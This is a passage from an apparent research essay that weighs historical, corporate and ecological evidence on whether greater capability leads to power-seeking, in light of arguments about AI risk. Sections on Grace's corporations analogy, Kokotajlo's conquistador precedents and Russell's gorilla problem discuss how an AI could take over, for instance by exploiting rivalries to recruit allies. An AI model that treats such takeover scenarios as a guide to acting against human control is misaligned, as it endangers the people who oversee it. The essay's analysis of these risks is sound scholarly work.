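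Takeovers can also favor managers who waste cash. Three of the lawsuit winners studied by Blanchard and colleagues made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other firms within three years. The researchers suggest that managers who leave cash in the bank invite a takeover by other managers who want to spend it. A manager with no desire to expand might then have to buy other businesses to keep the firm independent. Three firms are too few to establish this, but the mechanism matters for power-seeking because competition can make agents accumulate resources when they would prefer to stop, and agents that don't accumulate may disappear.

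To infer a motive, researchers need to see what managers do when competition and owners allow them a choice. The studies that come closest to observing this have conflicting results. Managers whose firms won lawsuits bought other companies and protected their own positions, while managers covered by antitakeover laws mostly left their firms as they were, though it is uncertain whether those laws protected them.

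### Does the AI argument prove too much?

Grace argues that the basic case for AI risk proves too much, because the same reasoning applied to corporations leads to a conclusion most people reject. In her version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is economically valuable. These goals differ from what humanity wants, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. This reasoning implies that they will take control of the future from people and leave a world about as bad as an empty universe. Yet people generally treat the problems that corporations cause as serious but manageable.

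The research on managers supports one of her premises well. Shareholders have boards, bonuses, lawyers and the power to sell the company, and they still have trouble getting managers to serve their interests. But these failures have led to bad acquisitions, high pay and neglected factories, with shareholders bearing much of the cost. Those harms fall short of what we should expect from corporations if wrong goals and great capability were enough for disaster.

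Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are made of humans, who can restrain them. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and a plan that would kill everyone would kill the directors too. She also considers the replies that corporations are not smart enough, or not coherent enough because their departments pursue different goals. She answers that the original argument would then have to mention these differences to apply to AI but not to corporations.

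Defenders can make that change fairly easily for the first reply, since an AI system has no human parts whose consent it needs. It might still depend on people for electricity, repairs and legal permission, so defenders must also explain how the system would manage without their cooperation. A corporation staffed entirely by AI systems, like the automated companies Patel expects, would fall in between, because it would have no employees to object but would still have customers, suppliers and a government.

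In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky develops the reply about intelligence, arguing that a corporation is much better than one person only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft, asked to play Go in 2010, could have done little better than choose its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff, and outsiders can often understand and predict its plans.

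Pennzoil, the largest of the lawsuit winners, is an example of that predictability. It won about $2.3 billion from Texaco after legal fees and taxes. A transfer between the two companies should have left their combined value roughly unchanged, but that value fell during the dispute. Blanchard and colleagues think investors foresaw that Pennzoil's managers would waste the money. An AI system that planned better than everyone else would be harder to predict. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a reason to think corporations could be safe when a superintelligence would not be, but it is not a reason to fear AI systems that are only about as capable as a good company.

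Competitors with similar abilities also restrain a firm that tries to control too much, as do courts and police with powers it lacks. AI systems would face laws and rivals too, including other AI systems, so these restraints on firms support the case for AI risk only if one system gets far ahead or several work together against people. Grace's comparison therefore counts most against AI risk in scenarios where many AI systems of similar ability compete under a working government.

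Corporations have behaved very differently where such restraints were weak. The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600. By the early nineteenth century it had a private army of well over 100,000 men and ruled much of India, where it collected taxes by force. The British government increased its control over the company in stages, but did not take over its Indian territories until 1858, after a major rebellion.

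## Historical records of conquest by states

The East India Company ruled India by conquest, which means taking territory by force, or the threat of force, in order to keep it. Conquest is a clear case of domination because the losing government gives up the land under duress and the inhabitants rarely have a say. States have conquered one another often enough, and differ enough in capability, for scholars to look for patterns.

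The definition leaves out invasions that replace a government without moving a border. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths but notes that the United States did not want those countries' territory.

Most research relies on a few datasets. The Correlates of War project, which began at the University of Michigan in the 1960s, lists independent states, their wars and the transfers of territory between them since 1816. A related project lists territorial claims, including those that never led to fighting. Fazal recorded when and how states ceased to exist. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, recorded attempts at conquest since 1918, including the ones that failed. Without records of the failures, we can't tell whether states stopped trying to take land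 or only stopped succeeding.

For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War project generally counted a country as a state only if it had at least half a million people and diplomatic missions from Britain and France. This rule excludes most African kingdoms and Native American nations, so figures for transfers between states miss much of what European powers and the United States conquered in the nineteenth century. Including those conquests would make the later decline look steeper.

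### Fewer conquests, or smaller ones

*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher, 2001) showed that states took territory by force much less often after the Second World War. About 80% of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% between 1946 and 2000. *The Internationalists* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2017) counted roughly one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but one every four years after 1948.

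In *State Death* (2007), Fazal reports that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that hardly any state has died violently since 1945. The Economist estimates that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, perhaps 1% of the world's people got new rulers through conquest. Given the world's population at the time, that is between 12 and 23 million people a decade.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, agrees that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. They now more often use a fait accompli, seizing a small area quickly and gambling that the owner will not fight to get it back. Argentina tried this in the Falkland Islands in 1982,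 but Britain fought and retook them. Attackers increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

States rarely get land by demanding it. Altman's earlier research note, *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), found 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a state to give up territory.

Many of these seizures bring the attacker little of use. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states have tried to take it since 1945. They argue that attackers more often want others to see them taking it, and that military officers sometimes seize land to advance their careers. An officer may earn a promotion by seizing a rock or a strip of desert that is of little use to the state, much as a manager may buy a business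 that does nothing for shareholders. The officer is still seeking power, but the state's own goals don't explain the seizure.

### Why large conquests became rare

Scholars usually explain the decline in conquest in one of three ways. States may have come to regard conquest as illegitimate, nuclear weapons and American power may have made it too dangerous, or land may have lost its value as wealth came to depend on industry and knowledge. Only the third explanation necessarily implies that states want territory less. The first implies this only if governments believe in the rule against conquest rather than just fear the penalties for breaking it. The second implies that states would take more territory if nobody could stop them.

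| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A norm against conquest | Small seizures decline along with large ones | Small seizures continued |
| Nuclear weapons and American power | More conquest where neither protects the victim, and when the United States withdraws | Borders in Latin America and Africa mostly held without much protection |
| Falling returns to land | Rich states lose interest first, and the decline follows economic growth | Industrial Germany and Japan conquered on a huge scale |

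Several changes in 1945 could have caused the decline in conquest that began then, so the timing doesn't show which of them did. Within a few months, governments signed the United Nations Charter, which bans the use of force against another state's territory, and the United States dropped the first atomic bombs and emerged as by far the richest power.

Altman finds that seizures of small, undefended areas have not declined, although a norm against taking territory should protect an uninhabited island as well as a province. He concludes that the risk of war is what restrains states, and that conquest has declined because war has, rather than the other way around.

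A defender of the norm against conquest can reply that people often break a rule in minor ways but still follow it in major ones. Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* points out that virtually all governments endorse respect for each other's territory. Governments that break the rule also tend to claim an exception or deny breaking it. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, notes that Vladimir Putin argued that Ukraine was not a real state, and that Rwanda's president denied involvement in the Democratic Republic of the Congo while supporting a rebel group there. These responses suggest that governments expect others to care about the rule, but not that they care about it themselves.

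Nuclear weapons probably help explain why the great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits this to the legal ban on force. Nuclear weapons can't explain why so many states without them or nuclear-armed allies also kept their borders. American power can explain more of these cases. In 1991, for example, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

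*Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) reviews evidence for and against the importance of a leading power. One study it cites found that states make more territorial claims when the great powers are weakened or distracted. But Latin American countries had resolved most of their border disputes by the 1930s, and none reopened a settled border during the Second World War, when the rest of the world was in chaos. Newly independent African states agreed to keep their colonial borders because nearly all of them had minorities who might want to leave, so each government had something to lose from changing borders. These states were mostly poor and depended heavily on land, which also counts against the idea that only rich states stop wanting territory.

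### Does conquest still pay?

If land has lost its value, the reason could lie with the attacker or the target. A modern economy may be hard to subdue and exploit, which would protect rich targets. Or a rich state may have better uses for its resources than occupying its neighbours. Gartzke and Rohner (2010), in *Prosperous pacifists*, distinguished between these explanations by entering each pair of states in their data twice, once with each state as the potential attacker. They found that the potential attacker's wealth, not the target's, was associated with less conflict over territory.

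Wealth might give a state less reason to start a war of conquest, even though it makes the war easier to win, because a rich state's soldiers cost more. Suppose an occupier wants to hold a region of a million people from which it can extract $1,000 per person a year, or $1 billion in total. Suppose also that it needs 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, a common rule of thumb, which means a garrison of 20,000. If each soldier costs $10,000 a year, the garrison costs $200 million and the occupier makes $800 million a year. A rich country might have to spend $200,000 a year on each soldier, so its garrison would cost $4 billion and the occupation would lose $3 billion a year.

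Schultz reports similar results from Jonathan Markowitz and colleagues (2020), who found that states are less likely to make territorial claims if they are more developed or depend less on natural resources. However, the relation may not be linear. *Violent Adolescence* (2005), by Charles Boehmer and David Sobek, found that states at a middling level of development were more prone to military conflict than the poorest or richest states. The poorest states lack the means to pursue their claims, while the richest have less interest in doing so.

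These results bear on the claim that capability leads to power-seeking, because they suggest that greater capability makes territorial conflict more likely up to a point and less likely beyond it. But the richest states also tend to be democracies with long-settled borders and American protection, so their restraint may not come from wealth itself.

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) is the main evidence that rich countries are still worth conquering. He studied occupations of industrial societies, including the Nazi occupation of western Europe, and argued that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from them. People in such societies depend on wages, railways and central administration, so an occupier who controls these can punish resistance severely. The German occupiers took a large share of French output for four years with relatively few troops.

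Liberman's argument changes the result in the example above. If the region produces $40,000 per person and the occupier can take a quarter of that, it collects $10 billion a year. Even the rich state with the expensive army would then gain $6 billion a year, before subtracting the costs of the war and any sanctions.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that such gains are harder to get from economies based on knowledge and international supply chains. A conqueror can seize a coal mine, but the engineers at a software company can leave, and foreign suppliers can stop delivering. No recent case tests this properly, because nobody has conquered a very advanced economy since the 1940s.

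If Liberman is right that conquest can pay, rich states are forgoing some profitable conquests. They would then have to be refraining because conquest is dangerous or because they think it is wrong, so their restraint would not show that they no longer have any use for other people's territory.

### The case that capable states expand

Military and economic strength are both parts of a state's capability, but they seem to affect the likelihood of war in opposite ways. Stuart Bremer (1992) studied pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found that war was more likely if the pair included a major power, but less likely if it included an advanced economy. Major powers have wider interests and can fight further from home, so they have more occasions for war than weaker states do.

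In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria asks why the United States expanded so little in the decades after its civil war, although it was becoming the world's largest industrial economy. In 1890 its army was smaller than Bulgaria's. Several American leaders wanted to expand. Secretary of State William Seward bought Alaska in 1867, but the Senate did not approve his treaty to buy islands in the Danish West Indies, and in 1870 it rejected President Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic. Zakaria argues that expansion was limited because the federal government was weak, even though the country was rich. The country expanded once the government had more money, officials and ships under presidential control. In 1898 it annexed Hawaii and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain.

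On this account, leaders wanted to expand before they had the means, and growing capability let them act on that desire. This is better evidence that capability helps states expand than that it makes them want to. The book also covers only one country, where expansion did eventually follow wealth. West Germany and Japan became rich again after 1945 and did not try to regain their empires, although both hosted American troops and relied on American protection.

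American expansion also slowed while the country was still growing stronger. Fazal notes that by the time Woodrow Wilson took office in 1913 and began to defend other countries' borders, the United States had finished its own conquests, including that of Native American lands, and no longer had clear ambitions for more territory. This looks like satiation, but only after the country had taken much of a continent.

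John Mearsheimer gives the most general argument for expansion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above states, and that great powers can hurt one another, cannot be sure of one another's intentions, want above all to survive, and act rationally. He argues that such a state cannot know how much power will keep it safe in ten or twenty years, so it does best to gain as much as it can while the risks are acceptable. Ideally, it would dominate its own region and keep any rival from dominating another.

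Mearsheimer's argument is very close to instrumental convergence. A democracy and a dictatorship may want different things, but both need to survive, and he argues that power is the best means to survival. Unlike Bostrom's argument, his depends on fear of other states. A state with no possible enemies would lack this reason to seek more power, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker might keep acquiring resources even if it were alone.

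Other realists (scholars who emphasise power in international politics) accept most of the assumptions but reject the conclusion. Kenneth Waltz argued that states seek enough power to be safe, because a state that seeks much more frightens others into combining against it. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany both provoked coalitions that defeated them. If Waltz is right, a state that understands its situation well will often restrain itself, so better judgement could reduce power-seeking.

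In a 1990 article, Mearsheimer predicted that rivalry among the European powers would probably return if both the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew their forces from central Europe. American forces stayed, so the peace within western Europe since then does not refute his prediction. But it does show that states can live for decades beside much stronger neighbours without either side arming for war against the other, as Luxembourg has beside France.

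Conquest may also lead to more conquest. Schultz cites a study by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues of Europe between 1490 and 1790, in which states that had grown through war were much more likely to grow again. This resembles the third link, from attainment to further seeking, but ambition need not change for it to happen. A king who captures a rich province can pay for a larger army, and a king who was unusually aggressive from the start will appear in the records as a repeated winner. Schultz adds that a state with limited aims may stop once it has what it wanted.

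### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses historical conquests to argue about AI. He responds to the idea that an agent could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined, either from the start or by growing much faster than the rest. He cites three conquests in which tiny forces defeated far larger societies within a few years.

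Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade for Portugal, a small and fairly poor country. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, failed to take Aden in 1513, and secured Hormuz in 1515.

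Kokotajlo attributes these victories mainly to advantages in technology and strategy, including skill at exploiting local politics. He estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. A conqueror who can recruit this way can start with fewer soldiers than his opponents, because each victory brings in more soldiers for the next.

Critics answered that disease was a large part of why the Spanish won. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, and an epidemic followed by a civil war had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, so it can't be necessary for conquests of this kind. The reply is partly convincing, but Afonso also conquered less. He seized ports he could supply and defend by sea, and did not try to rule India or Persia.

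Many of Cortés's soldiers were Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs who had their own reasons to fight. Without them, 500 Spaniards could hardly have taken a city of perhaps 200,000 people. This supports Patel's view that power comes from getting large numbers of people to work together. But it also suggests that an outsider can get that cooperation quickly if the existing powers hate each other, which is what Kokotajlo thinks an AI might do.

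Kokotajlo's cases are famous because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. In 1578 the king of Portugal invaded Morocco with a much larger army than Afonso ever had and died there with most of his nobles. A list of all the small European expeditions would give a better idea of how often modest advantages led to conquest. The successes still show that modest advantages can lead to conquest, which is enough to answer the claim that a takeover requires more power than everyone else combined.

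He warned in the original essay that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion.

The cases are also poor evidence about motive. Most Spaniards stayed at home, though they had the same steel and knowledge as the men who sailed with Cortés and Pizarro. Those men had volunteered for dangerous expeditions in the hope of gold and land, so they were greedier and more reckless than most of their countrymen.

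### Russia's war and other recent claims

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt to subdue a whole country, which governments had almost never tried since Iraq invaded Kuwait. In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, having already taken Crimea in 2014. In December 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, wrote that a peace agreement remained uncertain. It criticised the American government for pressing Ukraine to accept a quick deal and warned that a lopsided settlement would damage the ban on conquest (CNAS, 2025).

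Fazal wrote in 2022 that the war might lead more states to seize territory. By 2025 she thought the norm against territorial conquest was crumbling, though she still expected attempts to take entire countries to be rare. She was more worried about smaller seizures that provoke little response, such as Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. She suggests that the weak penalties Russia suffered for taking Crimea may have encouraged its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

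Altman's findings make the warning harder to assess. If small seizures never declined, a few recent ones are not a sign of change unless they have become more frequent. His book *Taking Territory* extends his data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College (*Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026)), and treats small seizures as persistent after 1945.

Several of the most powerful states now have territorial ambitions. China claims Taiwan, most of the South China Sea and land along its borders with India and Bhutan, although it has settled its border disputes with many more neighbours. President Trump has proposed that the United States buy Greenland, make Canada the 51st state and regain control of the Panama Canal, and he has refused to rule out force. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, argue that such threats endanger the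 principle that states may not take territory by force. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* adds that American security commitments had upheld that principle, so a change in American policy could matter more than a change elsewhere.

The American proposals are evidence against the idea that rich states have lost interest in land, though proposals are weaker evidence than attempts. They better fit the view that some leaders always wanted more territory but law, allies or voters held them back. But they could also reflect one president's preferences, and a change of leader can alter what a state seeks without changing its capability.

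Schultz estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had resolved their last one at least 20 years earlier. Only 7%, or 24 pairs, had a current dispute in which either side had used or threatened force in the previous two decades. New disputes are extremely rare between neighbours that have gone 20 years without one. So even if fear of the United States fades, most governments may have little reason to reopen settled borders.

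### Power without territory

A state can control resources, people and events without owning more land. Britain and France gave up nearly all their colonies after 1945, sometimes only after long wars, and the United States granted the Philippines independence in 1946. All three still sought power in other ways. The anthropologist David Vine has counted about 750 American military bases in some 80 countries and territories. Gartzke's research suggests that developed countries fight less over resources but more over other countries' policies and governments.

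Trade can also give a state control. A country that makes something others need, and that few others can supply, can threaten to withhold it. The Takshashila Institution's *The stability all states are seeking* (2026) reports that the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, that China has restricted American access to minerals, and that in late 2025 they agreed only to a pause. A state that can block a major trade route also has power over countries it could not invade. In February 2026, strikes on Iran and Iranian retaliation largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, one of the passages that Afonso fought for, and it remained largely closed in June.

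If we count bases and trade restrictions as power, it is hard to argue that the most capable states have stopped seeking it. They seem to have moved to methods that bring more influence for less money and danger, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But if every alliance, trade deal and research programme also counts, nothing a rich state does could be evidence against the thesis. A fairer test is whether capable states pass up low-risk chances to gain control. The United States could have conquered Canada or Mexico at almost any time in the past century and did not, even before either country had much to offer in trade.

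The newer methods also leave the weaker side more freedom. The United States kept large bases in the Philippines after independence, by agreement with the Philippine government. In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to renew the agreement, and the last American forces left the naval base at Subic Bay the following year. The American presence grew again under a new agreement in 2014, when the Philippine government had become more worried about China.

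## Comparisons of intelligence and dominance across animal species

A human and a beetle differ much more in capability than people, firms or states do, so comparisons between species can test a far wider range. These comparisons are also harder to interpret, because biologists have no single measure of a species' power. They use its total mass, the area it occupies, its effect on other species or how long it lasts, and species rank differently on these measures.

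### Measures of ecological dominance

In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated the biomass of each major group of living things, measured by the mass of carbon it contains. The table compares some of their figures with the figure for humans.

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon | Relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times |
| Marine arthropods, such as crabs and krill | 1 | 17 times |
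| Fish | 0.7 | 12 times |
| Land arthropods, such as insects and spiders | 0.2 | 3 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 1.7 times |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Antarctic krill (a single species) | 0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Termites | 0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.1 times |

Humans are the dominant mammal. They outweigh all wild mammals combined by about nine to one, or 23 to one if we include livestock. But humans make up only about 3% of animal biomass, and a single species of krill weighs nearly as much in total. These are rough estimates, and the figure for total animal biomass could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

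Livestock outweigh people, but people decide where cattle and pigs live, when they breed and when they die. A species' biomass therefore does not measure how much it controls. *Total biomass as a metric for biological invasion magnitude* similarly objects to ranking invasive species by their mass, because mass does not measure their effect on an ecosystem.

Species rank differently by geographic range. Humans live on every continent, while Antarctic krill live only in the Southern Ocean. Faurby and Antonelli (2018), in *Evolutionary and ecological success is decoupled in mammals*, studied the ranges of 242 groups of land mammals, using estimates of where each would live without human interference. Groups with larger bodies and a tolerance for varied climates had larger ranges but gained species more slowly. *Prolagus*, an extinct relative of rabbits, occupied its largest area in one geological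 epoch and had the most species in the next, when its populations were more isolated. The study did not test whether intelligence helps a group to spread.

Some species also have a larger effect on others than their abundance would suggest. Ecologists call them keystone species, a term that *A microbiologist's field guide to community ecology* traces to research on *Pisaster* sea stars. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed these sea stars, which have no brain, from a stretch of shore in Washington State. Without sea stars to eat them, mussels crowded out other species, and the number of species he was tracking fell from 15 to 8.

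Humans have not yet persisted for long. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, while animals much like today's horseshoe crabs have existed for hundreds of millions of years. Humans rank at or near the top for range and for their present effect on other species, but not for biomass or persistence. Grace's remark that elephants do not rule gnats is hard to dispute, but whether elephants are more successful than gnats depends on the measure.

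### Brain size as a measure of intelligence

No one can give the same intelligence test to a deer, a parrot and a frog, so most comparisons across many species use brain size. Larger animals have larger brains, partly because they have larger bodies to control. Researchers therefore usually calculate relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size.

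Across mammals, brain mass rises roughly with body mass to the power of two-thirds. If one species is eight times as heavy as another, its brain is expected to be 8^(2/3) = 4 times as heavy. If its brain is six times as heavy, its relative brain size is 50% greater than the other's.

Some evidence suggests that relative brain size tracks flexible behaviour. *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, 2009) discusses a correlation between birds' relative brain size and how often observers report them finding food in new ways. But brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons, and parts of a brain may serve smell or movement more than reasoning.

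Absolute brain size may be a better guide to intelligence than brain size relative to body size. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) found that it predicted non-human primates' performance on cognitive tests better than a measure corrected for body size. In *The evolution of self-control*, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species and also found that absolute brain volume best predicted performance. The tasks tested whether animals could resist an obvious but wrong response, which is only one part of intelligence.

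### Brains and survival in new places

People have often released animals outside their native range. These releases are close to an experiment because they put species with different brains into unfamiliar places. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) analysed more than 600 such introductions of birds and found that species with relatively large brains established themselves more often.

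*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) found the same pattern in mammals. It analysed about 445 introductions of 66 species, and 77% of the introductions led to a lasting population. Species with larger brains relative to their body size succeeded more often, even after the analysis accounted for the number of animals released, the variety of habitats each species used, how closely the species were related, and the region. The number released was an even clearer predictor of success, so a relatively smaller-brained species could do better than a larger-brained one if more animals were released.

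Absolute brain mass had no detectable relation to success (P = 0.84). This makes it harder to interpret the result as a benefit of intelligence, because absolute brain size was the best predictor of test performance in the studies by Deaner and MacLean. Relative brain size may still be the better measure of flexibility across mammals as different as mice and deer, or it may be associated with some other trait that helps a species settle.

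In several other comparisons, the link is weaker or missing:

- Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains were more successful invaders in six of seven regions of the world, but not in Australasia.
- John Drake found that parental care and fertility mattered for 39 species of introduced fish but brain size did not, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*.
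- *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* reports no link with relative brain size among parrots in the United States. The only clear predictor was how long ago the species had first arrived, though the researchers call their model cursory.
- A comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens, listed in the review *How to behave when marooned*, found that brain size did not predict which had colonised islands.

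Some of these failures may only reflect small samples. With 39 species, for example, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant. Parrots and crows all have large brains for birds, so comparing only these species could hide a link that exists among birds in general.

However, the crow result fits a broader one. Island birds have relatively large brains, but *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* finds that their ancestors were no brainier than those of birds that stayed on the mainland, and that their larger brains mostly evolved after they arrived. A researcher who looked only at living island birds could easily conclude that large brains had enabled them to colonize the islands.

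Even the positive results are about survival rather than dominance. An introduced species counts as a success if it maintains a population, whether or not it spreads or displaces other species. A few hundred deer surviving on an island would count, even though they don't control the island. The studies therefore support a link between intelligence and coping with change better than they support one between intelligence and power.

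Large brains also have a drawback, because they take a long time to grow. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer et al., 2016) studied 474 species and found that mammals with relatively large brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. These traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction, and the study found no direct benefit of brain size to offset this. If hunters kill a tenth of a population each year, a species that can replace a fifth of its numbers each year will recover, but one that can replace only a twentieth will shrink.

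The extinction and introduction results seem to conflict, but they concern different situations. Flexible behaviour may help a species find food in a new forest but do little for it when people cut the forest down. The extinction result also comes from a world that humans already dominate, so it cannot show whether large brains were a disadvantage before then.

### Rank within a species

Rank is closer to power than biomass or range is, because a high-ranking animal can take food or mates from others. In *Personality and problem-solving performance explain competitive ability in the wild* (2012), Ella Cole and John Quinn tested whether cleverer birds hold more of this power. They caught wild great tits, gave them a simple food puzzle in captivity and released them. Later they recorded how well the same birds competed at feeders that only a few could use at once.

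Cole and Quinn found that birds that were good at solving problems competed less well at feeders, while birds that explored a new room quickly competed better. They suggest that the birds follow different strategies, with some defending food and others finding new ways to get it. A weak bird may also have more reason to try a puzzle, since stronger birds keep it away from easier meals. Under either explanation, the birds seem to use problem-solving as a substitute for dominance.

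Other species show the opposite pattern. Ellis Langley and colleagues (2018) studied 18 captive male pheasants and found that higher-ranking males were better at learning where to find food. To check whether learning ability had raised their rank, the researchers tested other males as chicks and again as adults. Chicks that learned well did not go on to hold higher rank, so learning ability, at least on that task, probably did not cause the differences in rank.

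Rank can also affect how clever an animal appears. Christine Drea and Kim Wallen (1999) trained rhesus monkeys to find food in coloured boxes. Low-ranking monkeys did badly when high-ranking monkeys were present, but did just as well as them when the two groups were tested separately. The low-ranking monkeys had learned the task and were apparently holding back. Claudia Wascher and colleagues stress in their review *How does cognition shape social relationships?* (2018) that an animal's cognition can shape its social position and vice versa.

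In some species, rank has little to do with any kind of ability. A young spotted hyena normally takes a rank just below its mother's. Swedish family firms similarly passed to heirs whose test scores were only slightly above average.

Cleverness can occasionally win an animal power. At Gombe in Tanzania in the 1960s, Jane Goodall watched a low-ranking chimpanzee called Mike begin charging at rivals while banging empty kerosene cans together. They fled from the noise, and he became the alpha male without winning a major fight. Mike's rise is famous because it was unusual.

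### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave both species a wide range of tests, and neither was clearly more intelligent overall. Chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes, while bonobos did better at judging what others were attending to or trying to do.

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ greatly in lethal violence. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected records of killings from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and four bonobo communities, observed for a combined 92. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including suspected cases, and one suspected killing by bonobos. At the chimpanzee rate, bonobos would have committed about 33.

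Chimpanzees can gain territory by killing their neighbours. John Mitani and colleagues (2010) report that males at Ngogo in Uganda repeatedly killed members of neighbouring groups and then expanded their range by 22%, mostly into the area where they had attacked. A larger territory has more fruit, which can support more young. Land is useful to chimpanzees for much the same reason that Bostrom thinks resources are useful to any agent, although nobody knows whether the males attacked in order to expand.

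Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos at one site in the Congo attacked other males more often than male chimpanzees at Gombe did. The chimpanzees were more likely to attack in groups and to attack females. In both species, the more aggressive males mated more often.

The comparison counts against the idea that a given level of intelligence brings a given level of violent competition. It fits Bostrom's other claim, that similarly intelligent agents can have very different goals. But bonobos may have less to gain from conquest, since food seems to be more plentiful in their forests and females often form alliances against aggressive males. If so, the two species may have similar goals but face different dangers and rewards. With only two species, we can't separate these explanations.

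### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduces the danger from AI by comparing people with gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans about ten million years ago, and gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves.

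Humans became far more capable than gorillas and wanted some of the same land, which was enough to endanger gorillas without any hatred or plan to rule them. The comparison is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a more capable species could endanger another only through malice.

Intelligence alone may not have given humans this advantage. People have had brains about as large as ours for at least 100,000 years. Yet 12,000 years ago there were probably only about four million people, with a combined weight roughly a hundredth that of all the wild land mammals alive today. Human numbers have since grown about 2,000-fold without any increase in brain size, so something other than individual brainpower must explain most of that growth.

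But small numbers of people could already do a great deal of damage. By that time, hunters had probably helped to wipe out many of the world's largest mammals. They too had spears, fire and hunting methods that no single person had invented.

### Shared knowledge and individual intelligence

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich attribute human success mainly to cumulative culture, in which people learn from others, make small improvements and pass on the result. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they argue that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in most of the places people live. An Inuit hunter needs warm clothing, a kayak, a snow house, a lamp and a harpoon, and each has many parts that took generations to perfect.

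Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find a sea route through the Arctic. Ice trapped his ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, although Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. The men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to learn how to live there. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the local Inuit and survived.

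Franklin's crew was much larger than Amundsen's party of seven and needed far more food, so the two expeditions are not a clean comparison. But Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes other stranded explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, so the problem was not unique to Franklin.

Tests on children and apes also support the idea that social learning sets humans apart. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. Human adults would beat the apes at all of these tasks, but they have had years of teaching.

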